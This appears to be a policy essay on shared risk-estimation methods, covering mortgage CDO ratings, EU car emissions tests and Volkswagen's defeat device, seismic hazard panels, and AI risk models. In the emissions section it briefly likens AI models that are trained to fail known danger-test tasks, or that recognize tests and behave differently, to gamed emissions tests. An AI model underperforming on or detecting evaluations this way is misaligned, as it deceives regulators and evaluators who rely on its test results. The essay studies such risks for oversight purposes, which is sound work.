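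Some traders who expected BBB mortgage securities to fail still trusted the AAA ratings on CDOs made from them, which also suggests that belief in the ratings was sincere. In late 2006 a group at Morgan Stanley bet $2 billion against BBB mortgage securities. To cover the cost of the bet, it sold insurance on about $16 billion of AAA tranches of CDOs made largely from the same kind of security, and it lost $9 billion.

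Issuers could also shop between agencies. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers had picked the most generous agency. But more than 80% of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, so this kind of shopping can explain only a small part of the failure. It is doubtful that Fitch's 0.55 was really stricter, but if it was, Fitch's loss of business would fit a preference for lenient agencies.

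Poor data mattered more. Subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so most of the data came from years of rising house prices. Prices kept rising even during the recession of the early 2000s, which limited losses. In March 2007 an investment firm asked Fitch what would happen to its mortgage model if prices fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period. Fitch said the model would break down completely.

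The simple copula calculation roughly shows how much the correlation and the default rates each contributed. With S&P's default rate for BBB securities, the chance that more than 56% of them would default within three years is about one in 2.7 million at a correlation of 0.3 and about one in 660 at a correlation of 0.8. The actual outcome would be rare even at the higher correlation, so the assumed default rates were probably far too low as well. The Senate investigators likewise listed missing data on risky loans and falling house prices alongside incorrect correlation assumptions.

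### What the shared method contributed

The whole business depended on the assumed correlation. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said a value of 0.5 would have made CDOs of BBB mortgage securities unprofitable, so banks would presumably have built few of them. In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated the losses from the crisis at $1.4 trillion, of which $290 billion, about a fifth, was on CDOs made from mortgage and similar securities. The $290 billion is a reasonable first guess at the damage that depended on the shared assumption.

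The true share could be larger. By 2006 CDOs were buying about 90% of new BBB subprime tranches, and they had displaced investors who used to examine the loans and refuse bad ones. MacKenzie thinks it plausible, though unproven, that this let lenders become more careless, in which case the shared mistake also made the mortgages worse.

The same family of models did not fail everywhere, however. By July 2009, 78.6% of the AAA tranches of CDOs made from mortgage and similar securities had been downgraded, compared with 30% for CDOs made from company loans, although Moody's was still reviewing the company-loan CDOs. Much of the difference must come from the poorer quality of the assets in the mortgage pools, since the rating methods were similar.

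No regulator had prescribed the copula or the 0.3 correlation. Three competing companies had adopted the same kind of model, and the two that dominated the market had arrived at nearly the same correlation in different ways. Their estimates were therefore correlated, so a second AAA rating added little evidence that a tranche was safe. This weakens the credit-rating case as an argument against harmonization, because separate firms made the same error without it.

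American law barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from overseeing the substance of the rating models, so the best chance of catching the error was inside the agencies. Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one agency, out of curiosity, applied an early copula model to the home loans themselves to work out how often pairs of BBB securities would default together. They got a correlation of about 0.8. But they considered their method simplistic and were not responsible for rating mortgage CDOs, so they never wrote it up. Their simple model was related to the official one and differed mainly in starting from the loans instead of from finished ratings. Investors would probably have learned more from that calculation than from an AAA rating by another agency.

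## Car emissions: a fixed test, its decay and its replacement

European carmakers worked with one published emissions test for about two decades, whereas banks exploited the rating agencies' software for only a few years before the mortgage market collapsed. Many drivers record the fuel they buy, so researchers can track the gap between official and actual emissions year by year.

### The old laboratory test

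Until 2017, new cars in the European Union got their official carbon dioxide (CO2) figures from the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) test. A professional driver drove the car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations while instruments captured the exhaust. In a separate test, engineers let the car coast to measure its resistance on the road, so that the laboratory could set the rollers to match that resistance.

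Regulators wanted a fixed procedure because it makes results repeatable. But carmakers knew the whole test cycle in advance, and the rules left them a lot of room to manipulate the result. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) reports that, among other tricks, they removed optional equipment to save weight, taped over seams in the bodywork, took off side mirrors and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune an engine to run efficiently at the speeds used in the test. Carmakers also paid the companies that carried out the tests.

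For years little depended on the results. In 2007 the EU announced a binding limit on each carmaker's average CO2 figure, phased in from 2012 to 2015, and several countries began to tax cars by the same figure. No carmaker met the limit when the EU announced it. If they had left their cars unchanged, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car.

### Seventeen years of drift

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, compares official figures with fuel use on the road. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) provides the table's estimates, which are based on the fuel use that drivers log on Spritmonitor.de, a German website. The gap is the percentage by which real emissions exceed official ones, calculated here from the rounded figures.

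| Year | Official CO2 (g/km) | Estimated on the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2002 | 167 | 181 | 8% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2004 | 164 | 180 | 10% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2006 | 162 | 181 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2012 | 132 | 167 | 27% |
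| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2014 | 123 | 165 | 34% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2016 | 118 | 163 | 38% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Official emissions fell by 51 grams per kilometre and real emissions by only 19. On paper, carmakers met their 2015 target two years early.

Drivers who log their fuel are volunteers and may not be typical, so Tietge and colleagues also combined 15 sources covering 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The combined gap rose from 8% to 39%. Every source has some bias. Company-car drivers drive faster and have less reason to save fuel, and their gap in 2017 was 42%, compared with 36% for private cars. Magazine tests cover few cars and depend heavily on the route. When the Spanish website km77 lowered the top speed of its test drives and started them later in the morning, the gap fell by 18 percentage points for cars it had tested both ways.

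The size of the gap therefore depends on what counts as normal driving. The upward trend is much more certain, because it appears in all 15 sources and a constant bias can't produce a trend.

### How much of the gap was gaming

Reynaert and Sallee studied 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 Dutch drivers, most of them in company cars. The gap between official and actual fuel consumption was about 12% for the oldest models and almost 55% for those released in 2014. The gap still grew when they compared versions of the same model released in different years, and when they allowed for the date of each purchase and how far each person drove. They conclude that about 65% of the official improvement since the new policies began was false.

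This conclusion rests mainly on timing. The limit applied to all carmakers at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Reynaert and Sallee call their evidence suggestive. Some of the gap has other causes. For example, air conditioning became standard in new cars, but testers switched it off in the laboratory.

Engineering studies support the gaming explanation, however. Tietge and colleagues cite one study that attributes more than half of the gap to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory test. Another study they cite attributes more than a third to the resistance values used to set the rollers, though the two shares may overlap. Independent testers who measured that resistance got higher values than the carmakers had submitted.

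The gap grew at all ten of the brands that Reynaert and Sallee compared, and the spread between models hardly changed. They describe this as "an industry-wide shift". This is the pattern to expect when companies with similar costs game the same method. A regulator who only compared carmakers with each other would have missed the shift.

### Who gained and who lost

Reynaert and Sallee also simulated how gaming affected car buyers. In their main example, the law requires a 5% cut in average fuel consumption, and carmakers meet it entirely by gaming, which deceives buyers completely. Buyers are still €215 per household better off than if carmakers had complied honestly. They lose €17 by choosing cars based on false information, but gain €232 because carmakers pass on part of what they save by avoiding the cost of complying.

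This result depends on the assumptions. If carmakers could have complied by using technology that saves buyers more in fuel than it costs, gaming leaves buyers €375 worse off. Without any regulation, gaming costs them €24. Reynaert and Sallee kept the main conclusion in the version they published in 2021.

The public bears the other costs. Reynaert and Sallee value the difference between the apparent and actual cuts in emissions at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014. Governments also lost revenue because they taxed cars on emissions figures that were too low. Tietge and colleagues cite an estimate that this loss was about €10 billion in 11 countries in 2016.

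AI customers might similarly gain from a gamed risk estimate if it got them a product sooner or at a lower price, while most of the people exposed to a catastrophe would have no part in the sale. A regulator therefore can't rely on customers to complain, and it can't rely on competitors either. In the simulation, regulation roughly tripled what a single carmaker gained by gaming when its rivals were honest.

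### The fraud at Volkswagen

Most of these tricks exploited tolerances in the rules, but Volkswagen broke the law. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On ordinary roads the cars emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which are distinct from CO2 and damage people's lungs.

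Laboratory tests missed the fraud because Volkswagen had designed the software to pass them. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, found the discrepancy by driving diesel cars on the road with portable instruments. e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* credits the ICCT with helping to uncover the scandal.

A regulator can punish fraud, but it has to rewrite the test to stop companies from exploiting lawful tolerances. Lawful gaming may also be safer for companies when everyone does it. Reynaert and Sallee note that American regulators quickly forced Volkswagen's cars off the market, and doubt that regulators could have done this if most new cars had shared the problem.

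Training an AI model to fail the known tasks in a danger test resembles tuning an engine for the test cycle. A model that recognizes a test and behaves differently resembles Volkswagen's software, except that the behaviour could emerge in training without anyone at the AI company intending it.

### A new cycle and a test on the road

From September 2017 the EU phased in a new laboratory test, the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). It has a longer, faster cycle than the old test and stricter rules about how carmakers prepare the test car. The cycle is still fixed, and carmakers know it in advance.

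The EU added a test on public roads for nitrogen oxides and some other pollutants. A tester fits portable instruments to the car and drives it through towns, on country roads and on motorways. The rules limit the trip and the conditions but don't prescribe exact speeds, and the traffic and weather vary. This test became mandatory for most new cars in September 2019. The CO2 limits still depend on the laboratory figure.

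A varied test is harder to optimize against than a fixed one. Suppose engineers can cut a car's emissions by 20%, but only at a few speeds, which account for half of its emissions in the laboratory cycle and a tenth in ordinary driving. The laboratory figure would fall by 10%, but real emissions would fall by only 2%. If the official test were a drive in ordinary traffic, its figure would also fall by about 2%, so the carmaker would get credit only for the real improvement.

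Varying the test works only if it varies in the ways that matter. If the rules exclude very cold days, a carmaker can still let its pollution controls work badly in the cold. The Federal Reserve's yearly changes to its stress scenario achieved little because they didn't vary the test in the ways that mattered.

Results from varied tests are also harder to compare, since identical cars will produce different figures in different traffic. These tests are better suited to a pass-or-fail limit with some margin than to ranking cars or setting tax bands.

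### Results of the new laboratory test

*On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), the latest ICCT study, extends the drivers' records to 2024. It also uses data from fuel meters, which the EU has required in new cars since 2021. The meters record how much fuel a car has burned and how far it has travelled.

| Cars first registered in | Official test | Evidence from the road | Gap |
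|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NEDC | Drivers' records | 37% |
| 2018 | NEDC | Drivers' records | 30% |
| 2018 | WLTP | Drivers' records | 8% |
| 2023 | WLTP | Drivers' records | 12% |
| 2021 | WLTP | Fuel meters | 18% |
| 2023 | WLTP | Fuel meters | 19% |

These figures exclude plug-in hybrids. The new test clearly brought the official figures closer to real emissions, but much of the improvement is recalibration. According to the European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024), the WLTP figure for a petrol or diesel car is on average about 21% higher than its NEDC figure. If a car's real emissions are 40% above its NEDC figure, they are only 16% above its WLTP figure (1.40 / 1.21 = 1.16), though the car is no cleaner.

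The gap soon began to grow again. In January 2024, ICCT's *The gap between real-world and official values for CO2 emissions* put it at 14% for cars registered in 2022, up from 8% in 2018. The carmakers' association ACEA objected that the drivers' records were not fully representative. The meter readings support that objection, but they show a larger gap than the drivers' records do. A likely reason is that the website has mostly private cars, while the meters also cover company cars.

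It is less clear how fast the gap is growing. The 2026 study puts the gap in drivers' records at 11% to 12% for 2021 to 2023, lower than the earlier 14%. The ICCT had changed its conversion factors and its rules for discarding implausible records, which may explain the difference. The meters show a rise of 1.5 percentage points from 2021 to 2023 if car types are weighted by sales, but about 4 points if every reported car counts equally. The 2023 data cover only 13% of the new cars, so the sales-weighted figure is probably more reliable.

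Early meter data had a similar problem. The Commission's first estimate for 2021 was 21.2%, from a sample that covered 7% of that year's cars, mostly from a few manufacturers. Díaz and colleagues used far more cars and got 18%.

### One wrong assumption about plug-in hybrids

Plug-in hybrids can run on electricity or fuel, so their official CO2 figure depends on the share of distance they are assumed to drive on electricity. The EU prescribes the formula for this share, and its estimates were much too high. According to Díaz and colleagues, real emissions exceeded the official figures by 265% for plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 and by 401% for those registered in 2023.

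This is a common-mode error caused by a shared input. In the Commission's 2021 data, the average gap for petrol plug-in hybrids ranged from 170% to 345% across manufacturers, so the official figures greatly understated these cars' emissions for every manufacturer compared. The formula also rewarded carmakers for selling plug-in hybrids whether or not the owners charged them. From 2018 to 2023, the average official emissions of cars that burn fuel, including plug-in hybrids, fell by 16%, while their real emissions fell by 1%.

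The meters made the error measurable, and the EU adopted corrections for 2025 and 2027. But measuring an error doesn't guarantee that politicians will correct it. *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (electrive, June 2026) reported that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections.

### How often a method has to change

The NEDC's age doesn't explain its decay. The gap between test results and drivers' records grew by about one percentage point a year from 2001 to 2007, when little depended on the test, and by about three a year from 2007 to 2015. A regulator willing to accept ten more points after the 2007 announcement would have needed a new test by about 2011, but the EU didn't begin to introduce one until 2017.

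This suggests that regulators should count a test's age from when it begins to have serious consequences, not from when they first publish it. They also need to measure the gap, because the rate at which it grows can change. It stopped growing after 2015, and Tietge and colleagues suggest that this may be because carmakers had already met their target, had run out of loopholes, feared closer scrutiny after the Volkswagen scandal, or were selling fewer diesel cars.

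The gap has grown more slowly under WLTP, by less than one point a year in the drivers' records. The new test may be harder to game, but carmakers also had less need to game it because they could meet their targets by selling electric cars.

The gap tended to jump when carmakers introduced a new generation of a model. They do this every few years, whereas AI developers release new models every few months, so a fixed AI test could decay much faster.

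Changing a test often makes its results harder to compare over time. ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024) reports that official emissions of combustion and hybrid cars fell from 146 grams per kilometre in 2009 to 118 in 2022, with the later figure converted to the old scale. Without the conversion, the 2022 figure would be about 143, and the fall would look like 2% instead of 19%. The conversion factor is an average, so it can mislead people who compare an individual old car with a new one. Even the converted figures overstate progress, since real-world emissions fell by only about 6%.

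Regulators could instead keep the test and correct for changes in its accuracy. Díaz and colleagues want the EU to lower carmakers' future CO2 targets in proportion to any growth in the gap between official and real-world emissions. If the gap rose from 18% to 19%, for example, a target of 100 grams would fall to 99.2. Carmakers would gain nothing from the wider gap, and the official figures would remain comparable.

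This correction is possible because anyone can measure how much fuel a car has used. AI regulators could check estimates of ordinary cybercrime in a similar way, but not estimates of catastrophes that may never have happened. Official car emissions fell by 30% between 2001 and 2017, and fuel measurements showed that most of the improvement was false. If official estimates of catastrophic AI risk fell by as much, regulators would have no comparable measurement to check them against.

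## Earthquake hazard at nuclear sites: a common procedure that preserves disagreement

Seismologists can't check their most important estimates against measurements either, because an earthquake strong enough to damage a nuclear power station may strike a given site less than once in 10,000 years. Regulators still need an estimate of the hazard. After two large American studies gave conflicting estimates for the same sites, a committee standardized how experts should work together but left them free to disagree about the hazard.

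### What the experts estimate

*Seismic hazard* is the yearly probability that the ground at a site will shake more strongly than a given level. Engineers often express the level as a fraction of g, the acceleration of a falling object. The table shows median estimates that Savy, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, made for a research laboratory in Princeton, New Jersey.

| Peak acceleration of the ground | Yearly probability of stronger shaking |
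|---|---|
| 0.06g | 1 in 500 |
| 0.08g | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.13g | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.19g | 1 in 5,000 |

To calculate the hazard for a level a, analysts add up the contributions of all the earthquakes that could affect the site:

hazard(a) = Σ νᵢ × P(shaking exceeds a, given earthquake i)

Here νᵢ is the yearly frequency of earthquakes of type i, meaning those of a certain size in a certain place. This frequency comes from a *source model*. The probability comes from a *ground-motion model*, which describes how shaking weakens with distance.

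Experts disagree about both models. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) explains that scientists don't know what causes large earthquakes in the eastern United States, where they are rare. Experts therefore extrapolate from many small earthquakes to a few large ones, and have to judge how large an earthquake each region could produce. Competent experts can reach quite different conclusions from the same records.

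### Two studies of the same sites

In 1989 the Livermore laboratory published a study of all 69 nuclear power sites east of the Rocky Mountains for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, published its own study of most of the same sites that year. Livermore questioned experts individually about earthquake sources and ground motion. EPRI grouped its source experts into teams, and its own analysts chose and weighted the ground-motion models.

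At most sites the mean hazards from the two studies differed significantly, but the medians were much closer. This can happen when a few high estimates dominate the mean. If four experts estimate the hazard at 10 in a million per year and a fifth estimates it at 1,000 in a million, the median is 10 in a million but the mean is 208, and the fifth expert accounts for 200 of that. One expert with an extreme view can therefore outweigh the rest of a panel whose members are weighted equally. Budnitz and colleagues describe such an expert in an earlier study, who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of a scale of observed damage, would occur throughout the north-western United States.

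The NRC couldn't easily choose between the studies. Several follow-up projects failed to explain the gap fully, and some experts had worked on both studies. Analysts could avoid much of the problem by using medians, as Savy recommended for design at Princeton, but a median doesn't reflect how high the highest estimates are. If the fifth expert in the example is right, the true hazard is a hundred times the median. A regulator who wants to know the expected number of accidents needs the mean, the measure on which the studies disagreed most.

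In 1993 the NRC, EPRI and the US Department of Energy set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose seven members wrote the 1997 report. They chose not to rule on which study was right, and concluded mainly that results differed more because of procedure than because of science. Experts in earlier studies had spent too little time debating face to face and had been shown too little about how their estimates affected the final result. Often no single person or team was responsible for combining the estimates, and analysts had decided to weight all experts equally before knowing whether that made sense.

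### How the SSHAC procedure works

The committee defined four levels of study, with more expert participation at each level.

| Level | How the study gathers expert judgement |
|---|---|
| 1 | A *technical integrator*, usually a small team, reviews the published models and judges how credible they are |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts the scientists who developed the models or hold relevant data |
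| 3 | The integrator also brings those scientists together to debate in workshops |
| 4 | A panel of experts makes separate assessments, and a *technical facilitator/integrator* leads the panel and combines them |

Most questions don't justify a Level 4 panel, the most expensive option. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) reviewed early experience with the two upper levels. The NRC issued practical guidance in 2012, and *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) revised it.

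The most important rule is that the experts on the panel act as evaluators, not proponents. A *proponent* argues for a particular model, often one that he or she developed. An *evaluator* considers every serious model and decides how much weight each deserves. Panel members hear proponents defend their models in workshops. A listener who disagrees with an argument should still be able to explain it back to the person who made it. Panel members who keep acting as proponents can be removed, under criteria that the facilitator discusses with the panel in advance.

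After making their own assessments, panel members estimate the range of views that the whole informed scientific community would hold if it had seen the same evidence. The committee hoped the members would agree that the final distribution fairly represented the community's views, but they don't have to agree on the science.

The committee tried this in workshops on ground motion. The experts would have chosen different models if each could use only one, but when they assigned weights to the full range of models, their weights were "remarkably similar". The agreement is encouraging, but the experts had just heard the same arguments in the same room, so a separate panel might have chosen different weights.

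### A small logic tree

Analysts combine the weighted models in a *logic tree*, in which each disagreement is a fork and each branch has a weight. Suppose a regulator wants to know how often shaking at a site will exceed 0.3g. Under source model A, a large earthquake strikes nearby once in 10,000 years, and under source model B once in 1,000 years. Under ground-motion model X, 5% of these earthquakes shake the site beyond 0.3g, and under model Y 30% do. The experts weight A at 60% and B at 40%, and X at 70% and Y at 30%. Multiplying along each path gives four possible answers.

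| Source model | Ground-motion model | Combined weight | Hazard, per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 42% | 5 |
| A | Y | 18% | 30 |
| B | X | 28% | 50 |
| B | Y | 12% | 300 |

The weighted mean is about 58 per million years and the median is 30. If the regulator had instead prescribed A with X, the most credible combination, every plant in this position would have reported 5, less than a tenth of the mean. The experts gave that combination a 42% weight, so they think it is more likely wrong than right.

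The tree also shows a regulator where more research would help most, which a single prescribed calculation does not. The path through B and Y has only a 12% weight but accounts for 63% of the mean, so evidence against either of those models would lower the mean a lot.

Real trees have many more forks, and they produce a distribution of hazard at every level of shaking. But a tree can contain only models that somebody has proposed. If the true hazard is 2,000 per million years because of a fault nobody knows about, it lies outside the tree's range.

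### What to do with an outlier

Budnitz and colleagues prefer to weight panel members equally, but they allow exceptions for an expert whose view is far from everyone else's and who can't support it with good data or reasoning. They treat the panel as a sample of a larger community. If one of five experts holds a view that only one scientist in a hundred shares, giving that expert a weight of 1/5 overstates how many scientists share it. In the earlier example, reducing the fifth expert's weight from 1/5 to 1/100 lowers the mean from 208 to about 20 in a million.

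This is a reasonable way to measure scientific opinion, but a lone dissenter is sometimes right. The few rating agency specialists who calculated a correlation of 0.8 before the mortgage crisis would have been outliers among their colleagues. The facilitator also has to guess how many scientists share a view, and in the example that guess changes the answer tenfold.

In practice, the rule also treats high and low estimates differently. Budnitz and colleagues advise facilitators not to bother reducing the weight of an unusually low estimate, because it hardly affects the mean. If the fifth expert had said 0.1 instead of 1,000, including that estimate would have lowered the mean only from 10 to 8. Facilitators therefore have a reason to question experts who raise the mean but not those who lower it. Each decision may be sensible, but together they can push the estimate down.

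### Reviewers who follow the work

Budnitz and colleagues strongly recommend *participatory peer review*, in which independent reviewers follow a complex study from the start and comment at every stage. The reviewers examine both the science and the process, including whether the experts heard all the serious alternatives. Budnitz and colleagues thought it was risky to wait until the report was nearly finished, because a serious flaw found then could mean redoing much of the work.

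Switzerland provides the most detailed record of such a review. In 1999 its nuclear regulator, now called the Swiss Federal Nuclear Safety Inspectorate (ENSI), told the operators of the country's nuclear power stations to update their hazard estimates. They responded with PEGASOS, a Level 4 study of four sites that ended in 2004. According to ENSI's *PEGASOS*, the regulator assessed the study mainly positively, but noted a substantial spread in the results and suggested refinements that could reduce it.

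The operators then paid for a revision, as they wanted results that would stay valid for a long time. *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment of nuclear power plants* (Renault, 2014) describes the decision from the point of view of swissnuclear, the operators' organization, where Renault worked. The revision ran from 2008 to 2013 and involved 25 key experts from eight European countries and the United States (swissnuclear, 2024).

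ENSI (2015) rejected them. Its reviewers had attended the workshops and made 396 comments during the project. They praised the new work on ground motion and on how soil amplifies shaking, and thought those parts were usable. But they found the source model unacceptable, and every hazard figure depended on it.

### How the Swiss revision failed

The project's managers had planned only a small update of the source model because they expected it to make little difference. ENSI accepted that plan in 2008 but told them to test the assumption. In 2009 the tests showed that the maximum magnitude mattered more than expected, and ENSI asked the managers to consider a new round of expert assessments. They refused, saying that the project was a refinement and not a complete reassessment, and refused again when ENSI repeated the request in 2011.

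The four teams of source experts finished their work that year. They didn't see the combined earthquake rates that their choices implied until the project's final meeting, in May 2013, when it was too late to change anything. Participants in the original PEGASOS study had seen similar results while they could still revise their models.

The teams' estimates of the largest possible earthquake hardly overlapped. For the area around the Leibstadt power station, two teams gave over 90% of the weight to maximum magnitudes below 6.1, while a third team's range began at 6 and the fourth team's distribution peaked at 7. An earthquake one unit of magnitude larger releases about 32 times as much energy. Every team was supposed to represent the same scientific community, so ENSI took the gap as a sign that the teams hadn't discussed their reasons enough.

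The revision generally lowered the mean hazard. In its late-stage review, ENSI noticed that much of the change seemed to come from the source model, the part on which the project had spent the least effort, so it examined that model more closely. Reviewers who had followed the project for five years still learned something important from the final report, which supports having both kinds of review.

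Swiss operators had an interest in a lower hazard estimate, but ENSI attributed the failure to a weak process and did not accuse anyone of bias. Klügel (2016) writes in *Evaluating the results of a site-specific PSHA* that the scientists worked completely independently of the sponsors, though he was a risk analyst at one of the power stations.

In its reply to the rejection, swissnuclear (2015) stressed that participatory reviewers are supposed to follow a project as it proceeds. ENSI had done so and had put its warnings in writing years before the project ended, but it had no way to make the managers act on them. To avoid influencing the experts, its reviewers stayed silent in workshops and spoke to the managers afterwards, and the managers decided what to pass on. This protected the experts' independence but let the managers keep the source work closed. A rule that certain objections must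 be resolved before the next stage begins might have saved several years.

ENSI also asked the project to have other people recalculate the results with different software. The project declined, saying such checks were not standard practice. ENSI pointed out that American analysts had been doing them since the 1980s.

According to Stäuble Akcay (2019), ENSI ended the Level 4 process by legal order on 26 May 2016, after 18 years of investigations. The process had begun by leaving the hazard estimates to experts, but ENSI now set the hazard for every site itself, with a replacement it called a "hybrid model". Operators had until the end of 2020 to prove that their power stations could withstand earthquakes at the new hazard levels.

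### One regional model for the eastern United States

EPRI, the U.S. Department of Energy and the NRC instead jointly sponsored a new source model for the central and eastern United States, which they published as *Central and Eastern United States Seismic Source Characterization for Nuclear Facilities*. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reports that the model took four years to produce and replaced models in use since the late 1980s.

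The old models needed replacing. According to NRC's *Implications of Updated Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates*, the agency's staff opened a formal inquiry in 2005 into how higher hazard estimates affected existing plants in the region. In March 2012 the NRC asked every American nuclear plant to re-evaluate its seismic hazard. Two large studies with many experts had not prevented a later upward revision of the region's hazard estimates, though scientists had also learned more in the meantime.

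Sharing the regional model saves each plant from paying for its own, and it ended the dispute between the Livermore and EPRI studies. But plants across half the country now depend on the same set of sources and weights, so an error there would affect all of them. The NRC's advisory committee may have found such an error. While reviewing at least three licence applications, its members noticed that the stated uncertainty was hardly greater for very strong shaking than for weak shaking, although experts have far less evidence about very strong shaking. According to NRC records, the committee asked for a briefing on whether this was a general feature of the new regional calculations.

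The members could spot the pattern because several plants had used the same approach. Analysts can also replace one part of the model at a time. In more recent site reports, NRC staff kept the regional source model but replaced EPRI's 2013 ground-motion model with a newer one. NRC's *Seismic Activities Related to the Process for the Ongoing Assessment* lists site evaluations issued between 2023 and 2025. As with the Dutch chemical software, a common structure makes it fairly easy to correct the estimates for every site once someone finds a mistake.

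### Would another panel reach the same answer?

If the procedure works, two separate panels should produce similar distributions from the same evidence. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by giving two separate full panels the same sites and data. The nearest comparison comes from Switzerland, where some of the revision's experts also worked on SHARE, a European hazard project that ran at the same time. SHARE's experts considered maximum magnitudes no lower than 6.9, while the Swiss revision included values as low as 5.5. The Swiss revision also gave lower central estimates of the hazard.

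This comparison doesn't count heavily against the procedure, because ENSI had concluded that the project applied it badly to the source model. But ENSI also had doubts about the ground-motion work, which it accepted. The experts' methods were so new that it was unclear whether another qualified group would have followed the same approach or obtained similar results. ENSI also observed that the ground-motion and soil experts mostly kept to proponents' views in their joint workshops and seemed hesitant to represent the wider community. Even after years of training in the procedure, experts may find it hard to stop defending their own models.

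### Shared data and shared experts

The SSHAC procedure does not try to keep experts independent. Budnitz and colleagues call complete independence "virtually impossible" and want every panel member to see all the data and models. This deliberately raises ρ, the error correlation in the statistical model. The students whose separately written programs failed together had not discussed their work, so a panel that spends years in the same workshops will presumably share more mistakes.

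The four Swiss source teams, for example, disagreed widely about maximum magnitudes, but they all used the same revised earthquake catalogue, which lowered every magnitude above 4 by 0.1. Earthquakes typically become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so this shift cuts the estimated number above any given magnitude by about a fifth. The project attributed the whole change in the source model's contribution to this shift. ENSI objected that very few data from larger earthquakes supported the shift. If it is wrong, all four teams made the same error, and their disagreement about other things would make their estimates look more independent than they were.

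These studies also draw on some of the same specialists. Kevin Coppersmith sat on the original committee and helped write the 2009 and 2018 guidance. According to biographies published by EPRI, he also led the source work for a nuclear site in South Africa and reviewed a study of 41 sites in British Columbia. Few people have this experience, and a reviewer who has run a study knows where one can go wrong. But reviewers with the same background may also see the same practices as normal. A sponsor could reduce this risk by including at least one reviewer from outside the field.

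The committee answers the general objection by saying that it was not seeking independent votes. Experts who have seen all the evidence are less likely to disagree because one of them missed a paper or misunderstood a question, so their remaining disagreement should reflect real uncertainty. Sharing the evidence removes many individual errors, but it can't reveal a mistake that the whole community makes.

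### What the weights conceal

A weight of 40% is a judgement that nobody can check, though it looks like a measured probability. In the small logic tree, swapping the weights of source models A and B raises the mean hazard from 58 to 80 per million years. If a regulator compares only the mean with a limit, that single number hides the experts' disagreement, much as a prescribed formula would.

The committee anticipated part of this problem. It requires each expert to document a personal assessment and take responsibility for it, and the facilitator to explain how they arrived at the combined distribution. If experts find fixed weights artificial, the facilitator may combine their views by written argument instead. This documentation let ENSI see that the four Swiss teams' magnitudes barely overlapped, which the average alone would have hidden.

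ENSI called the spread of the first study too wide in places and criticized the second study partly because its teams had failed to converge. A wide spread sometimes comes from poor discussion, but if reviewers regularly treat it as a defect, experts will learn to produce narrower distributions whether or not they know more.

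## Alternative models, rotation and adversarial review for AI

The 22 experts at the 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe leaned towards using several AI risk models, and saw the variety as an advantage. One reason was that regulators need different models for different decisions. They need a model that is clear near a threshold when judging whether an AI system has crossed it, and one that shows how each safeguard interrupts an attack when comparing safeguards. The experts also thought that comparing models would help with uncertainty, because agreement between models built on different assumptions justifies more confidence in the result, while disagreement shows analysts which assumptions matter most.

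It may also be too early to settle on one method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and attributes it to the speed of technical change.

### Scenario chains and Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues compare two candidates: the scenario chain that underlies Murray and colleagues' six-step method, and a Bayesian network that some of the workshop paper's own authors developed for cyber threats.

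The grid example shows how the two can differ. Suppose half of all grid operators are well prepared. Attackers break into their networks 2% of the time, and 0.2% of those break-ins do catastrophic damage. For the other half, the figures are 8% and 1.8%. The averages across operators are still 5% and 1%, so an analyst who multiplies averages along a chain gets 0.01 catastrophes a year, as before. A network treats preparation as a cause of both events:

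20 × (0.5 × 0.02 × 0.002 + 0.5 × 0.08 × 0.018) = 0.0148

This is almost 50% higher, because the operators that attackers get into most often are also the ones that suffer most.

That realism requires many probabilities. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight, and one with ten needs 1,024, most of which experts would have to guess. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Most current risk models avoid estimating so many probabilities by assuming that their inputs are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware evade detection.

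Murray and colleagues' method estimates yearly damage, while the network estimates the probability of crossing a threshold. To compare them, a regulator would have to prescribe one quantity for both to calculate, such as the probability that an AI model adds more than $1 billion of damage a year.

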